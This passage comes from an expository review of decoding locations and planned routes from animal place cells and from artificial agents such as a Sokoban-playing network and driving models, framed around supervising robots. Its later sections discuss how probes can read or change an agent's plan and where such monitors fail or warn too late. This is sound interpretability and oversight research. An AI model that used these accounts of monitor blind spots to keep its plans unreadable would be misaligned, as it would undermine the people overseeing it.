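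The trained network had 307 place-like units and 58 grid-like units, and most of the grid-like units received no direct input. Place-like units appeared first, as place cells do in young rats. When the researchers joined two rooms by removing a wall, the separate lattices gradually merged into one as training continued. This is a good answer to the complaint that grids appear only when researchers train networks to produce them. Grids appeared even when the network received no movement signal, though it could probably infer movement from changes in its sensory input.

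The results are still sensitive to details of the design. Across ten random seeds, the network formed an average of 30 grid-like units, with a standard deviation of 19, whereas the number of place-like units hardly varied. Letting units both excite and inhibit reduced the grid-like units from 58 to 3, and letting the network learn a constant offset for each unit eliminated them. Wang and colleagues used a score of 0.3 as the threshold for calling a unit grid-like, but lowered it to 0.1 when they compared 1,000 combinations of settings. The network also formed only one module. Finally, Wang and colleagues generated the sensory input so that nearby places looked alike, which means the input already contained some of the geometry.

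### Carrying a decoder over to a robot

Suppose an engineer tries to read a warehouse robot's position with a method developed for grid cells, which looks for groups of units whose activity forms a torus, calculates each group's phase, and combines the phases. The method would fail on most of the networks that Schaeffer and colleagues trained, because they track position well without any grid-like units. The engineer might conclude that the robot has no position estimate, even though an ordinary decoder trained on known positions would have found one. There is also no strong reason to expect a large network to form grids, since Dorrell and Whittington's calculations show that place-like codes are best when there are more units than places to tell apart.

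Finding a lattice wouldn't solve the problem either. If the network has only one module, and its pattern repeats every 91 centimetres, the module's phase can't show which aisle the robot is in or how far along it has gone. The missing information might be in units with no recognisable pattern, which a decoder that kept only the grid-like units would discard. Retraining the robot with a different target could also change the spacing or remove the lattice, and the engineer would then have to fit the decoder again.

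The band-like units complicate correcting the robot's position estimate. If the robot's wheels slip and the estimate is off by half a metre, an engineer who altered only the grid units might see the decoded position become correct while the robot kept navigating by the old estimate.

The experimental procedure does carry over. An engineer can fit a nonlinear decoder to the whole network's activity at known positions, and check for rings and tori rather than assume them. In a simulator, the engineer can then shift the phase in one candidate group of units at a time and see which shift makes the robot stop half a metre early.

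## Decoding planned routes and replay in animals

The decoders described so far estimate where an animal or agent is now, but a plan concerns places it has yet to reach. Neuroscientists can look for those places in a rat's neural activity with the same Bayesian formula, because place cells sometimes fire for places where the rat isn't.

This happens in two main situations. When a rat pauses, many of its place cells may fire within roughly a tenth of a second, in the order the rat would pass their preferred places on a run. This is called replay, and it usually coincides with a sharp-wave ripple, a brief and very fast oscillation in the hippocampus. When the rat runs, shorter sequences occur about eight times a second, one in each cycle of the slower theta rhythm. In each sequence, the decoded position starts near the rat and moves away, usually forwards. Neuroscientists call this a theta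 sweep.

### From a burst of spikes to a route

Ólafsdóttir and colleagues describe the usual way to find replay. The experimenter picks out candidate events, either from ripples or from moments when the cells' combined firing rises far above its average, for example by three standard deviations. The experimenter then divides each event into windows of about 10 milliseconds and calculates the probability of each place in every window. On a straight track, this gives a grid of probabilities for time against place. If the event represents a run, the high probabilities lie along a sloping line, and the experimenter scores the event by how well the best line fits.

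For example, the ten successive windows of an event might decode to positions 20, 40, 60 and so on up to 200 centimetres along a track. The decoded position then moves 1.8 metres in 90 milliseconds, or 20 metres per second. That is 20 times the speed of a rat running at a metre per second, which is a typical speed-up for replay.

Random firing will sometimes produce a sloping line too. To find out how often, the experimenter scrambles the data, for instance by swapping the place maps among the cells, and scores the event again. After at least 100 rounds, the real score's rank among the scrambled ones shows how likely such a good fit is by chance. This estimate depends on what the experimenter scrambles. Place cells tend to fire several spikes in quick succession, and a shuffle that assigns those spikes to different cells breaks up a pattern that has nothing to do with routes. Real events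 then outscore the scrambled ones too easily. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues suggest running several kinds of shuffle and keeping only the events that pass them all.

Estimates of how common replay is still vary widely with the method. Takahashi (2015), in *Episodic-like memory trace in awake replay of hippocampal place cell activity sequences*, accepted 552 of 2,820 candidate events as replay, or about 20%. Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences*, used a decoder that allows smooth movement and sudden jumps, and found spatially continuous activity in about 95% of ripples. In 35 to 47% of ripples, depending on the rat, the activity mainly represented a part of the maze that the rat was not in.

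### Sweeps at a fork

*Is there a pilot in the brain?* recounts Adam Johnson and David Redish's 2007 report that when rats paused at a fork in a maze, their place cells briefly fired for places ahead. The decoded position ran down one arm at a time while the rat stayed where it was, as if the rat were considering its options. In later recordings, such sweeps switched between the left and right arms from one theta cycle to the next. Comrie, Frank and Kay note in *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* (2022) that this alternation did not reliably predict which way the rat would turn. The rats may still have been deliberating, since an animal weighing two options would represent both.

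A more serious problem is that the same alternation occurs when the animal has nothing to choose between. Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, recorded from 16 rats as they looked for scattered food in an open arena 1.5 metres square. They detected a sweep in the activity of entorhinal and neighbouring cells in about half of the theta cycles. Each sweep reached about 22 centimetres from the rat, roughly 24 degrees to one side of its head direction, and the next usually went to the other side. Of runs of three successive sweeps, 79.8% alternated, compared with 61.1% when the researchers shuffled the directions.

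The sweeps extended into places that the rats had never visited and could not reach, and they continued during REM sleep. Place cells in the hippocampus produced similar sweeps about 19 milliseconds later, so the hippocampus may inherit them. Vollan and colleagues interpret the alternation as an efficient way to sample the surroundings. *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation* attributes the alternation to cells responding less after they have been active, a mechanism that requires no decision.

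Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026), in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, tested whether automatic alternation could look like deliberation. They simulated a rat running up the stem of a T-shaped maze, with entorhinal sweeps that pointed alternately 20 degrees left and right, regardless of the maze's shape. Each sweep moved at 8 metres per second for 50 milliseconds, ending 40 centimetres from the rat, about 38 centimetres ahead and 14 to the side. When the rat was further back on the stem, that point was off the maze, but the decoder could choose only positions on the maze. The decoded position alternated between the two arms, although the simulation included no deliberation.

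Nakano and colleagues then examined recordings that Vollan's group had made in a real maze. The hippocampal sweeps also alternated on return trips and at a corner where the rat could turn only one way. Planning may still influence sweeps sometimes, and Nakano and colleagues cite evidence that objects important to the animal affect them. But alternation at a fork is no longer good evidence of a decision. An engineer could also mistake a robot's activity for a decision, because a decoder that can output only "aisle 4" or "aisle 5" will output one of them even when the activity represents neither.

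Slower activity may predict the turn better. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* describes a decoder with 120-millisecond windows that identified a rat's choice well above chance while the rat was still on the stem shared by both routes. But if the rat is supposed to alternate, its last turn predicts its next one, so the activity could reflect either turn.

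### Routes to a remembered goal

Replay is stronger evidence of planning, at least when the rat has to work out a new route. In *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) trained four rats in an arena two metres square with 36 reward wells. Each rat alternated between searching for chocolate at an unpredictable well and returning to a home well for more. The home well changed each day, and the search well never repeated in the first 19 trials of a day, so each of those trips home was new.

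The researchers recorded up to 250 place cells at once and decoded 2,028 routes from activity during pauses. The routes lasted 104 milliseconds on average and covered between 40 centimetres and 2 metres, and all passed two kinds of shuffle test. When the rat was away from home, the decoded routes ended at the home well much more often than anywhere else. Time spent at the well doesn't explain this, because other places where the rats had spent longer did not stand out as endpoints.

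To compare a decoded route with the rat's movements, Pfeiffer and Foster drew circles of increasing size around the rat and measured the angle between the points where the route and the rat's actual path crossed each circle. The decoded routes were closer to the path the rat took next than to the one it had just taken, even during the first 19 trials. They also matched the next path when the rat went somewhere other than home, and home appeared less in those routes. The rats did not tend to face the way they were about to go, so the routes did not simply reflect what was in front of them.

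This is good evidence that replay can contain information about an upcoming route. But these comparisons average over many events, while a supervisor wants to know about a single one. The home well was also the only place where the rat could count on a reward, which might be enough to make it prominent in replay. Reward is a weaker explanation for why replay also matched the rat's route on trips to other places. Judging by its full title, *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples* found that learning had this effect "without" goal-oriented theta sequences, so sweeps might not have revealed the goal.

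### Replay that doesn't match the next choice

Gillespie and colleagues designed a task that separates past rewards from the next choice. Four rats chose among eight arms, only one of which gave a large reward. After a rat collected between 4 and 15 rewards there, the goal moved to another arm without warning, and the rat had to search for it. Before each choice, the rat had to hold its nose in a central port for 2 to 20 seconds, which left plenty of time for replay.

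While the rats were searching, about 20% of their replays of other parts of the maze depicted the previous goal, compared with 12.5% if replays were spread evenly over the eight arms. Replays of the arm the rat was about to enter exceeded chance in only two of the four rats, and only slightly. The arm it had just visited was replayed less often than chance. The previous goal was still replayed the most after the rats had found the new goal and were returning to it reliably. Rats stopped favouring an old goal within a few trials, but they continued to replay it more than other arms while they found and used at least two new goals. A supervisor who took the most replayed arm to be the rat's destination would have expected it to go to the previous goal.

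The researchers also used statistical models to try to distinguish correct choices from mistakes by how often the rat had replayed each kind of arm beforehand, but the models performed at or very close to chance. Replaying the old goal made a rat neither more nor less likely to go there, so it did not work as a warning either. Replay of the current goal became consistently more frequent only after about five rewards, which could help explain the prominence of Pfeiffer and Foster's home well. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay helps preserve memories of rewarded places and of places the rat has not visited recently.

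The two experiments need not conflict. Gillespie's rats were thoroughly trained and had to remember which arm to enter, whereas Pfeiffer and Foster's had to cross an open floor from a new starting point. Replay may follow the upcoming path more closely when the animal has to work out a route. Results in humans fit this idea. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found more replay of possible future paths before choices where planning was more useful. After learning the outcome, people replayed paths they had visited less in the recent past.

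The animal's location during a replay may matter too. Takahashi's rats ran around a figure-of-eight maze, where they had to follow a light on some trials and alternate sides on others. Only replays at the fork reliably predicted which kind of trial was about to earn a reward. In one replay on a light-guided trial, the decoded route led to the side opposite the rat's previous goal, but the reward was on the same side as that goal.

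Rats also replay places they avoid. In Ormond, Serka and Johansen (2023), *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, four rats chose among three arms on the way to food, and two of the arms gave them a shock. At the fork, one rat twice replayed a route up a shock arm before choosing the safe one. A supervisor who mistook those replays for plans would have stopped the rat unnecessarily.

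The 98 replays in the study showed no bias towards the safe arm. When the researchers left out the trials on which the rat had no choice of arm, they also found no bias towards the next or previous arm. Ormond and colleagues do not rule out planning, because the sample is small and most of the replays occurred while the rat was shut in between trials. They also note that other researchers have linked replay both to places an animal wants to reach and to places it wants to avoid. The planning hypothesis therefore makes no definite prediction about which arm the rat should replay in a maze containing both.

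Some replays seem to have no destination. Comrie and colleagues cite findings that replay can resemble random paths through a familiar space, as it does after rats have foraged in the open. In a random walk, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time. The standard line fit assumes a constant speed and could easily miss such paths, which would make replay look more purposeful than it is. Comrie and colleagues also describe rats whose replay favoured the way to water when they were hungry and the way to food when they were thirsty.

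In most of these experiments, the researchers decided when and where the animal could move. In *Replay and representation dynamics in the hippocampus of freely flying bats*, Forli, Fan and colleagues (2025) let six Egyptian fruit bats choose when and where to fly as they foraged, and recorded 2,887 replays of their flights. About 69% of replays occurred when the bat was away from the start of the replayed flight. Only 11% of forward replays occurred close in both place and time to a take-off on the replayed flight. Most replays were therefore not previews of the next flight.

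The bats also show that a decoder designed for one species can fail on another. As a bat flew, its decoded position swept ahead of it in sync with its wingbeats, mostly without a theta rhythm. An experimenter who used theta cycles to find the sweeps would have missed most of them. Replays of flights averaging 11 metres took about as long as replays of flights averaging 6 metres, so the decoded position moved faster in replays of the longer flights.

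### What a decoded route can mean

A decoded route may be one the animal has chosen, one of several options, a dangerous one or one it remembers. Pfeiffer (2018), in *The content of hippocampal “replay”*, adds that it may be a by-product of how groups of cells were already connected. The decoder's output can be identical in all these cases because its formula relates firing only to places, not to whether the animal has been there, expects to go there or wants to.

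How much a replay of arm A should change a prediction depends on how often the animal replays A before going there and how often it does so before going elsewhere:

$$\frac{P(\text{goes to A}\mid\text{replays A})}{P(\text{goes elsewhere}\mid\text{replays A})}=\frac{P(\text{goes to A})}{P(\text{goes elsewhere})}\times\frac{P(\text{replays A}\mid\text{goes to A})}{P(\text{replays A}\mid\text{goes elsewhere})}$$

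With eight equally likely arms, the odds that the rat will choose arm A are 1 to 7 before any replay. If the rat replays A on 60% of the trials when it goes there and on 30% of the others, the last ratio is 2, so the odds become 2 to 7 and the probability rises from 12.5% to 22%. If the ratio is 1, as it roughly was for the previous goal in Gillespie's experiment, the replay doesn't help predict the next choice, however accurately the decoder reads it. The experimenter has to record many choices to find the ratio.

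Pfeiffer and Foster cite experiments in which electrical stimulation during ripples impaired rats' working memory. This suggests that replay matters for working memory, but the stimulation interrupts whatever the rat is replaying, whether that is the next arm or an old goal, so the experiments don't show what it means when a rat replays a particular route. A more informative test would be to interrupt only replays of one arm and see whether the rat became less likely to enter it.

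A decoder can also miss a plan that runs through unfamiliar ground. In *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, rats rested after seeing a cue for food in a maze arm they had not yet explored. To test whether the rats' cells had fired in sequences for that arm, the researchers compared the order of firing during the rest with the order when the rats later ran along the arm. The researchers could recognise the route only after the rats had taken it, which would be too late for a supervisor.

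### Rats that navigate with their place cells

In the studies above, researchers recorded activity and then looked for behaviour that matched it. In *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain–machine interface*, Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) instead used the decoded place to control what happened next. They put rats on a spherical treadmill inside a screen showing a virtual arena. Each rat first ran to a series of visible goals for about 40 minutes, and the researchers trained a neural network to decode its position in the arena from the activity of its place cells.

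The researchers then disconnected the treadmill. The display now moved the rat towards the decoded position, which was updated every tenth of a second. To reach a goal and get its reward, the rat had to produce the place cell activity for places it had not yet reached.

Three rats managed this with little training, and a fourth failed. The three took 15.1 seconds per goal on average, compared with 6.9 when they ran there, though smoothing of the decoder's output accounted for a few seconds of the difference. The researchers calculated that the same trajectories would have taken much longer to reach goals in shuffled places, which suggests that the rats were not just wandering through their mental maps. The rats often ran on the disconnected treadmill, but less in later trials. In 10 of 161 trials the rat stayed still, and it reached the goal every time.

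In a second task, the rat stayed at the centre of the arena and had to move a virtual object to a goal and hold it there for up to three minutes. The decoded position averaged 15 to 19 centimetres from the goal, depending on the rat, again much closer than to shuffled goals. The rats usually turned towards the goal, but turning alone would not have been enough, because the decoder estimated a location in the arena, not a direction.

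This is stronger evidence than a correlation between replay and the next choice. The researchers chose arbitrary goal locations, so the rats' habits could not explain why the decoded positions matched the goals. The reward also depended on reaching that particular goal, so the researchers could not decide afterwards that a decoded place had been an option or a danger. Because the decoded position changed the display, the rat could see and correct errors. Seeing the goal probably did not produce the activity by itself, since the rats had also seen goals from a distance while running, and the decoder had then given their own location.

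The experiment shows that rats can activate the representation of a distant place to reach a goal, but not that replay expresses an intention. The rats kept these representations active for seconds at a time, and they would have held the object near the goal just as well without the brief bursts of activity in which replay occurs. Lai and colleagues say it is unknown whether animals can control what they replay.

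The task also tied the decoded place to the rat's goal, because the rat was rewarded only when the two matched. Outside such a task, a rat that wants to reach the far corner has no particular reason to keep its place cells active for that corner. Similarly, a robot may not keep its destination readable if its training never rewarded it for doing so.

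## Decoding plans from artificial agents

Training doesn't usually reward a game-playing network for keeping its plans readable either. But in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) decoded one such agent's route before it moved. When they then changed the route inside the network, the agent usually followed the new one. The agent is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no separate model of the game for trying out moves, so any planning had to develop during training. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses that evaluation to choose what to do.

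### A game with irreversible mistakes

In Sokoban, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets in an 8 by 8 grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner without a target stays there and the level is lost. The agent and any onlooker can both see the whole board, but the onlooker can't see which box the agent will push to which target, or by which route.

The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a recurrent design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory has three layers, each laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. To update a square, a layer combines that square's numbers with its neighbours', using the same weights everywhere on the board. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a "tick". The nine updates let information travel across the board.

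Agents of this kind solve more levels when researchers make them wait before their first move. That suggests they use the time to plan, but complicated rules of thumb might also produce the improvement.

### Two arrows for each square

Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan in this game would consist of facts about individual squares. They looked for two such facts, the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. They got the correct answers by letting the agent finish the level and looking back at what it did.

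For each layer and each quantity, they trained a linear decoder that reads only the 32 numbers stored at one square. It computes a score for each of the five answers,

$$s_k = w_k \cdot g_{x,y},$$

where $g_{x,y}$ is the list of numbers at square $(x,y)$ and $w_k$ is a list of 32 weights for answer $k$. The highest score wins. Five answers with 32 weights each make 160 parameters, which is too few for the decoder to work out a Sokoban solution by itself. The researchers trained it on 3,000 episodes and tested it on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels.

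The right answer for most squares is "never", so accuracy would be misleading. If "never" were right 90% of the time, a decoder that always gave that answer would be 90% accurate. The researchers instead used the macro F1 score. Each of the five answers gets a score that balances how often the decoder is right when it gives that answer against the share of true cases it catches, and the macro F1 is the unweighted average of those five scores. The decoder that always answers "never" would score 0.19.

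The decoders that read the agent's memory scored far higher than decoders of the same kind that read the raw board. A raw-board decoder that reads only one square is at a disadvantage because it has no information about where the targets are. When the decoders read a 3 by 3 patch instead, the raw-board version improved a lot and the memory version hardly at all. The network had evidently already gathered, at each square, most of the nearby information relevant to that square's future. That information could still be a good guess about where boxes usually go rather than a plan that the agent works out and follows.

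### How the decoded plan forms

When the researchers drew the decoded arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. They often formed a complete solution early in the level. By decoding after every tick, the researchers could watch the routes grow. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target until the two parts met. Several routes could grow during the same tick.

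The agent also revised its routes. In one level, the decoded plan was first to push a box down a short corridor to a target, which would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, the arrows showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another level, the plan was first to push two boxes to the same target, although one of them could reach only that target. The arrows for the other box then switched to a different target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the agent replanned around it.

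These are selected examples, many from levels that the researchers designed to make the plans easy to see. The measurements over 1,000 episodes are less likely to reflect selection. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, giving it 15 extra ticks, the decoded arrows matched its later behaviour increasingly well over those ticks. They also tested copies of the agent saved during the first 50 million steps of training. Copies from which the arrows could be decoded more accurately tended to solve more additional levels when given extra ticks.

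The decoded plans often contained mistakes, especially about how the agent would walk when it wasn't pushing a box. Later steps almost always corrected them, and Bush and colleagues suspect that many were options the agent considered on the way to its final plan. An alarm that went off at the first sight of the blocked corridor would therefore have been false, much as it would have been for the rat that replayed a route to a shock before choosing the safe arm. A supervisor could wait for the arrows to stop changing. Waiting is harmless in Sokoban, because the boxes don't move while the agent thinks, but it could be dangerous on a road.

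Another test used boards with no agent on them. The network still connected the boxes to targets, although nothing could push them, and in some levels the plan disappeared after many steps. So the arrows may be better described as a solution for the boxes than as an intention to carry it out. The difference rarely matters on an ordinary board, but it could matter for a robot waiting for permission to move.

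### Changing the route

To test whether the agent uses the decoded plan, Bush and colleagues added a decoder's weights for the answer they wanted to the memory at a square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

This raises the decoder's own score for answer $k$ by $\lVert w_k\rVert^2$, so a report of $k$ from the decoder is unsurprising. The important test is whether the agent behaves differently.

The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. In one set of levels, the agent had to walk to the part of the board that held the boxes, and in the other it had to push the last box to a target. At each step, they added "never" to squares on the short route. They also added one arrow at the start of the long route until the agent or the box had passed it. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control,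 they used random vectors of similar length.

| Layer changed | Agent's route, decoder's vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, decoder's vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Such an experiment needs a control because disturbing the short route, even with random vectors, was sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. The results varied greatly between random vectors, but the decoder's vectors still did much better, especially in layer 3.

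The researchers supplied only the start of the long route, and the agent worked out the rest. In the published examples, the arrows decoded four steps later trace the whole detour, including squares the researchers hadn't altered. This is stronger evidence of a plan than a change in the next move would be. For a supervisor, adding "never" to a square is roughly like painting a keep-out zone on a conventional robot's map, though for boxes it failed about one time in five. The researchers tested 25 hand-built layouts of each kind, reflected and rotated to make 200 levels.

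### The mechanism in the weights

A decoder can find a plan without explaining how the network makes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained much of this process for another DRC with three layers and three ticks, trained on 10 by 10 boards. They treated its memory as 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square, and found that they could read many of them without a decoder. In a "push right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means that a box there will go right.

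They called 59 of the channels path channels because these hold the routes of the boxes and the agent. To test this division, they erased what the path channels carried over from one step to the next, while letting the network recompute them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

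Some path channels hold moves for the next ten steps or so, and others hold later moves. This lets the network store two plans for one square, such as one box that will soon cross it moving right and another that will later cross it moving down. Bush's box arrows, which record only the next push, would show only the first.

The network builds a route by spreading activity from square to square. For the "push right" channel $R$ along a single row, a much simplified version of the rule is

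$$R_{\text{new}}(x) = a\,R(x-1) + b\,R(x+1) - c\,B(x) - d\,O(x).$$

The first term extends a route forward from the square on the left, and the second extends it backward from the square on the right. $B(x)$ marks places where the route has to stop, and $O(x)$ is the activity of the channels for other directions at the same square. Suppose a box stands on square 2 and its target is square 7. The box has to move right from each square from 2 to 6. Signals from the picture of the board switch on square 2, where the box starts, and square 6, the last square before the target. One update adds squares 3 and 5, and the next fills in square 4 from both sides. Working forward alone would take four updates. Other connections turn the route from one direction to another, but they are weaker, so the network tends to plan straight routes.

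The same rule removes bad routes. An obstacle puts a negative number at one end of the route, and the forward and backward terms spread it towards the other end until the route disappears and another can take its place. This would explain the revisions that Bush and colleagues saw.

When two routes compete, subtracting $O(x)$ makes the stronger one suppress the weaker. In one level, a box could go right and then down, or down and then right. Both routes were active at first, but within two steps only the slightly stronger one was still active. When the researchers deleted the connections between the "right" and "down" channels, both routes stayed active.

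The agent usually chooses short routes because they connect first. Training penalized it 0.1 points for every step, but the activity along a route doesn't encode the route's length. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. They also got it to solve a 40 by 40 level by multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4, which kept longer routes from fading. Being able to predict the effects of such changes is good evidence that the explanation is right, even though 21 of the channels remain unexplained. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starts.

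They think the earlier probes find "a predictive, not causal representation" because the probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the route. To compare their channels with the probes, they measured how often changing the memory made the agent take a different next move that they had chosen. For the boxes, the channels did only slightly better than a probe, at 86.3% against 82.5%. For the agent's own walking, the scores were 53.2% and 20.7%, so the criticism applies mainly to walking. Both walking scores include moments when the agent was pushing a box and its walking channels had little influence. The agent was walking freely in Bush's levels for the agent's route, which may be why the interventions there worked so well.

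### Predicting the next five moves

A plan that the agent uses may still give a supervisor little information beyond what is on the board. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) tested this by training networks to predict a Sokoban agent's next five actions, counting a prediction as correct only if all five were right. One version received only the current board and action, and another also received the agent's internal state.

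The gain in accuracy depended on the kind of agent. MuZero plans explicitly, by trying out moves in a learned model of the game before each decision. When the predictor also received the sequence of moves that MuZero had explored most, its accuracy rose from 40% to 87%. Some predictions were still wrong, partly because MuZero searches again at every step and may switch to a different plan. The plan decoder that Arghal and colleagues trained on a language model did far worse.

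Access to a DRC agent's memory improved predictions only moderately. IMPALA, an agent that is not thought to plan, also became somewhat more predictable when the predictor could see its internal activity. Better prediction therefore does not prove that an agent has a plan, because the activity may simply describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. The DRC's memory may also contain more than this result suggests. Chung and colleagues trained their DRC for 25 million steps, a tenth as long as Bush's, and the predictor had to find any plan in the raw activity. A predictor given the decoded arrows might have done better.

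They also painted one empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The internal states of the DRC and IMPALA didn't help predict this. The blue square had no effect on the reward, so the agents probably ignored it. Similarly, a delivery robot that has never lost reward for driving over a cable might have no record of the cable. A supervisor would do better to decode the robot's route and compare it with a separate map of the cables.

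A simpler way to forecast what an agent will do is to run a copy of it. Chung and colleagues put copies of the DRC and IMPALA agents into a learned model of Sokoban and let them play five steps ahead. The predictor did better with these simulated moves than with MuZero's plan. But the learned model was almost exact, and both the model and the agents were deterministic. When the researchers made the model too small, had the game ignore a quarter of the agent's actions, or showed the agent's position slightly wrong, predictions from simulation generally lost more accuracy than predictions from an explicit plan. Simulation is therefore a strong choice in a warehouse with an accurate digital copy, but reading the plan becomes more attractive where people and traffic are hard to simulate.

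### Position 50 to 100 steps ahead

ForageWorld, described at the start, is harder than Sokoban because the agent sees only 9 by 11 cells of a 96 by 96 landscape at a time and has to remember the rest. Simmons-Edler and colleagues decoded the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead and interpret this as evidence of planning. Two details of the experiment make that interpretation doubtful.

Training rewarded the agent for surviving, but also required it to output its position relative to its starting point and penalised the squared error. When the researchers removed this requirement, decoding of both past and future positions fell to chance. The decoder was therefore reading a position code that the requirement had produced, so the result doesn't show that survival rewards alone lead a network to form a readable map or plan. The requirement also helped the agent, which did worse in large arenas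 without it, and engineers could easily add it to a robot's training.

The other problem is the chance baseline, which the researchers calculated from how far the agent moves on average. They didn't compare the decoder's errors with those of a decoder that receives the agent's current position and heading, which any onlooker with a map would know.

A calculation gives an idea of how well such a decoder could do. Imagine an agent with no destination that moves one cell per step and picks a new random direction every 20 steps on average. After $t$ steps, its average progress along its present heading is

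$$20\left(1-e^{-t/20}\right)$$

cells, or about 18 cells after 50 steps. Guessing that it will stay where it is gives a typical error of about 36 cells. Guessing that it will be 18 cells further along its heading reduces the error to about 30. The heading helps less at 100 steps, but the edges of the arena then help more, since an agent near the eastern edge is likely to end up further west. An agent that wanders without a plan could thus give above-chance decoding at both distances. The real agent turns less randomly than this and spends much of its time asleep, so both current position and heading may tell an onlooker more.

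Another result suggests that the decoder relied mainly on the agent's current position. The researchers could decode future positions relative to the starting point, but not relative to the agent. If the memory contained a destination, one might expect to be able to decode the direction and distance the agent was about to travel. A linear decoder could have missed this, because converting between the two kinds of coordinates means rotating them by the agent's heading. Still, Simmons-Edler and colleagues overstate this result when they write that the agent predicts its future position "with high accuracy", since they measured only decoding above chance.

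Their study of the agent's behaviour suggests a better test. They fitted a statistical model to 7,978 choices of which food patch to revisit. The agent preferred patches it had visited recently and where it had seen more cows, and avoided those where it had met more predators. An onlooker who kept track of these things could make a fair guess about the next patch. If the agent's memory when it was 50 steps away from a patch predicted its choice better than this model did, that would be real evidence that the agent had a destination.

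### From grids to roads and robots

The Sokoban result is the clearest case of a plan decoded from a learned agent, but it depends on the agent's memory having a separate place for each square of the board. This layout let the researchers know where to look for the direction in which a box would leave a square, and where to write in a different direction. The Sokoban world is also small and fully visible, and it doesn't change between moves. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a network without recurrence and in a small version of Pac-Man, but say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

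In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied similar probes to driving, a task closer to robotics. They studied three networks trained on recorded traffic or in simulations that use it. The decoders predicted where the car itself and nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later, and the researchers compared them with decoders given the raw input. Because the networks receive a list of vehicles and a map instead of camera images, each vehicle has its own 128 numbers inside the network, which a researcher can read or change.

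In one test, the researchers changed the numbers for another vehicle so that its predicted path crossed the car's own. In another, they corrected a wrong prediction. The car's decoded plan then changed in 36 of 59 cases for a network trained to imitate drivers, 37 of 58 for one trained by reinforcement learning, and 40 of 64 for a traffic prediction model. This suggests that the networks use their predictions about other vehicles when planning. The evidence is weaker than Bush's because the decoded plan changed, not how the car drove. The decoders also divided the road into squares 12.5 metres wide, too wide to show which lane a car will be in.

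The near-collisions are more worrying for a supervisor. In the imitation network, the signal for the vehicle about to be hit was weak until the last second before impact, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in a second. The reinforcement learning network showed a similar pattern, though it had few collisions to study. A monitor that waited for the network to predict the danger would get its warning too late, however good the decoder was. It might be more useful for the monitor to compare the decoded predictions with the car's sensor data. If the sensors show a vehicle closing in while the predictions place it somewhere harmless, the monitor could brake before the network corrects its prediction.

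Camera-based robots present a more basic problem, because their internal activity may have no separate place for each square or vehicle. Choosing what to decode is also hard. For a warehouse robot that moves pallets, one could decode which way a box will leave a square, but folding a towel has no obvious equivalent. A method that works in one domain may also not work in another. In *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination*, Wichers, Tao and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict a later state of the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules. They could often display the states in between by applying the network's own output layers to its intermediate activity, but the method failed on a larger chess network.

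AI agents could help find the right quantities to decode. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave groups of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent, but no internet access, and asked them whether it planned. With the best set-up, the groups rediscovered on average 75.8% of the original study's findings. They were better at finding things to decode than at changing the Sokoban agent's behaviour, and they didn't discover that it plans from both ends. Other systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2% of the findings, partly because they chose unsuitable things to decode early and built their later experiments on them. The original paper had been public for more than a year, so the models may have seen it during training.

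Engineers can also design a robot so that its plans are easier to find. They could give a mobile robot a memory laid out like the floor, as in the Sokoban agent, and let each part of the memory exchange information mainly with its neighbours. Researchers would then have an obvious place to look for a planned route, and could test it by writing "never" into the part of the memory that represents a doorway and checking whether the robot goes another way.

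## Whether artificial networks have anything like replay

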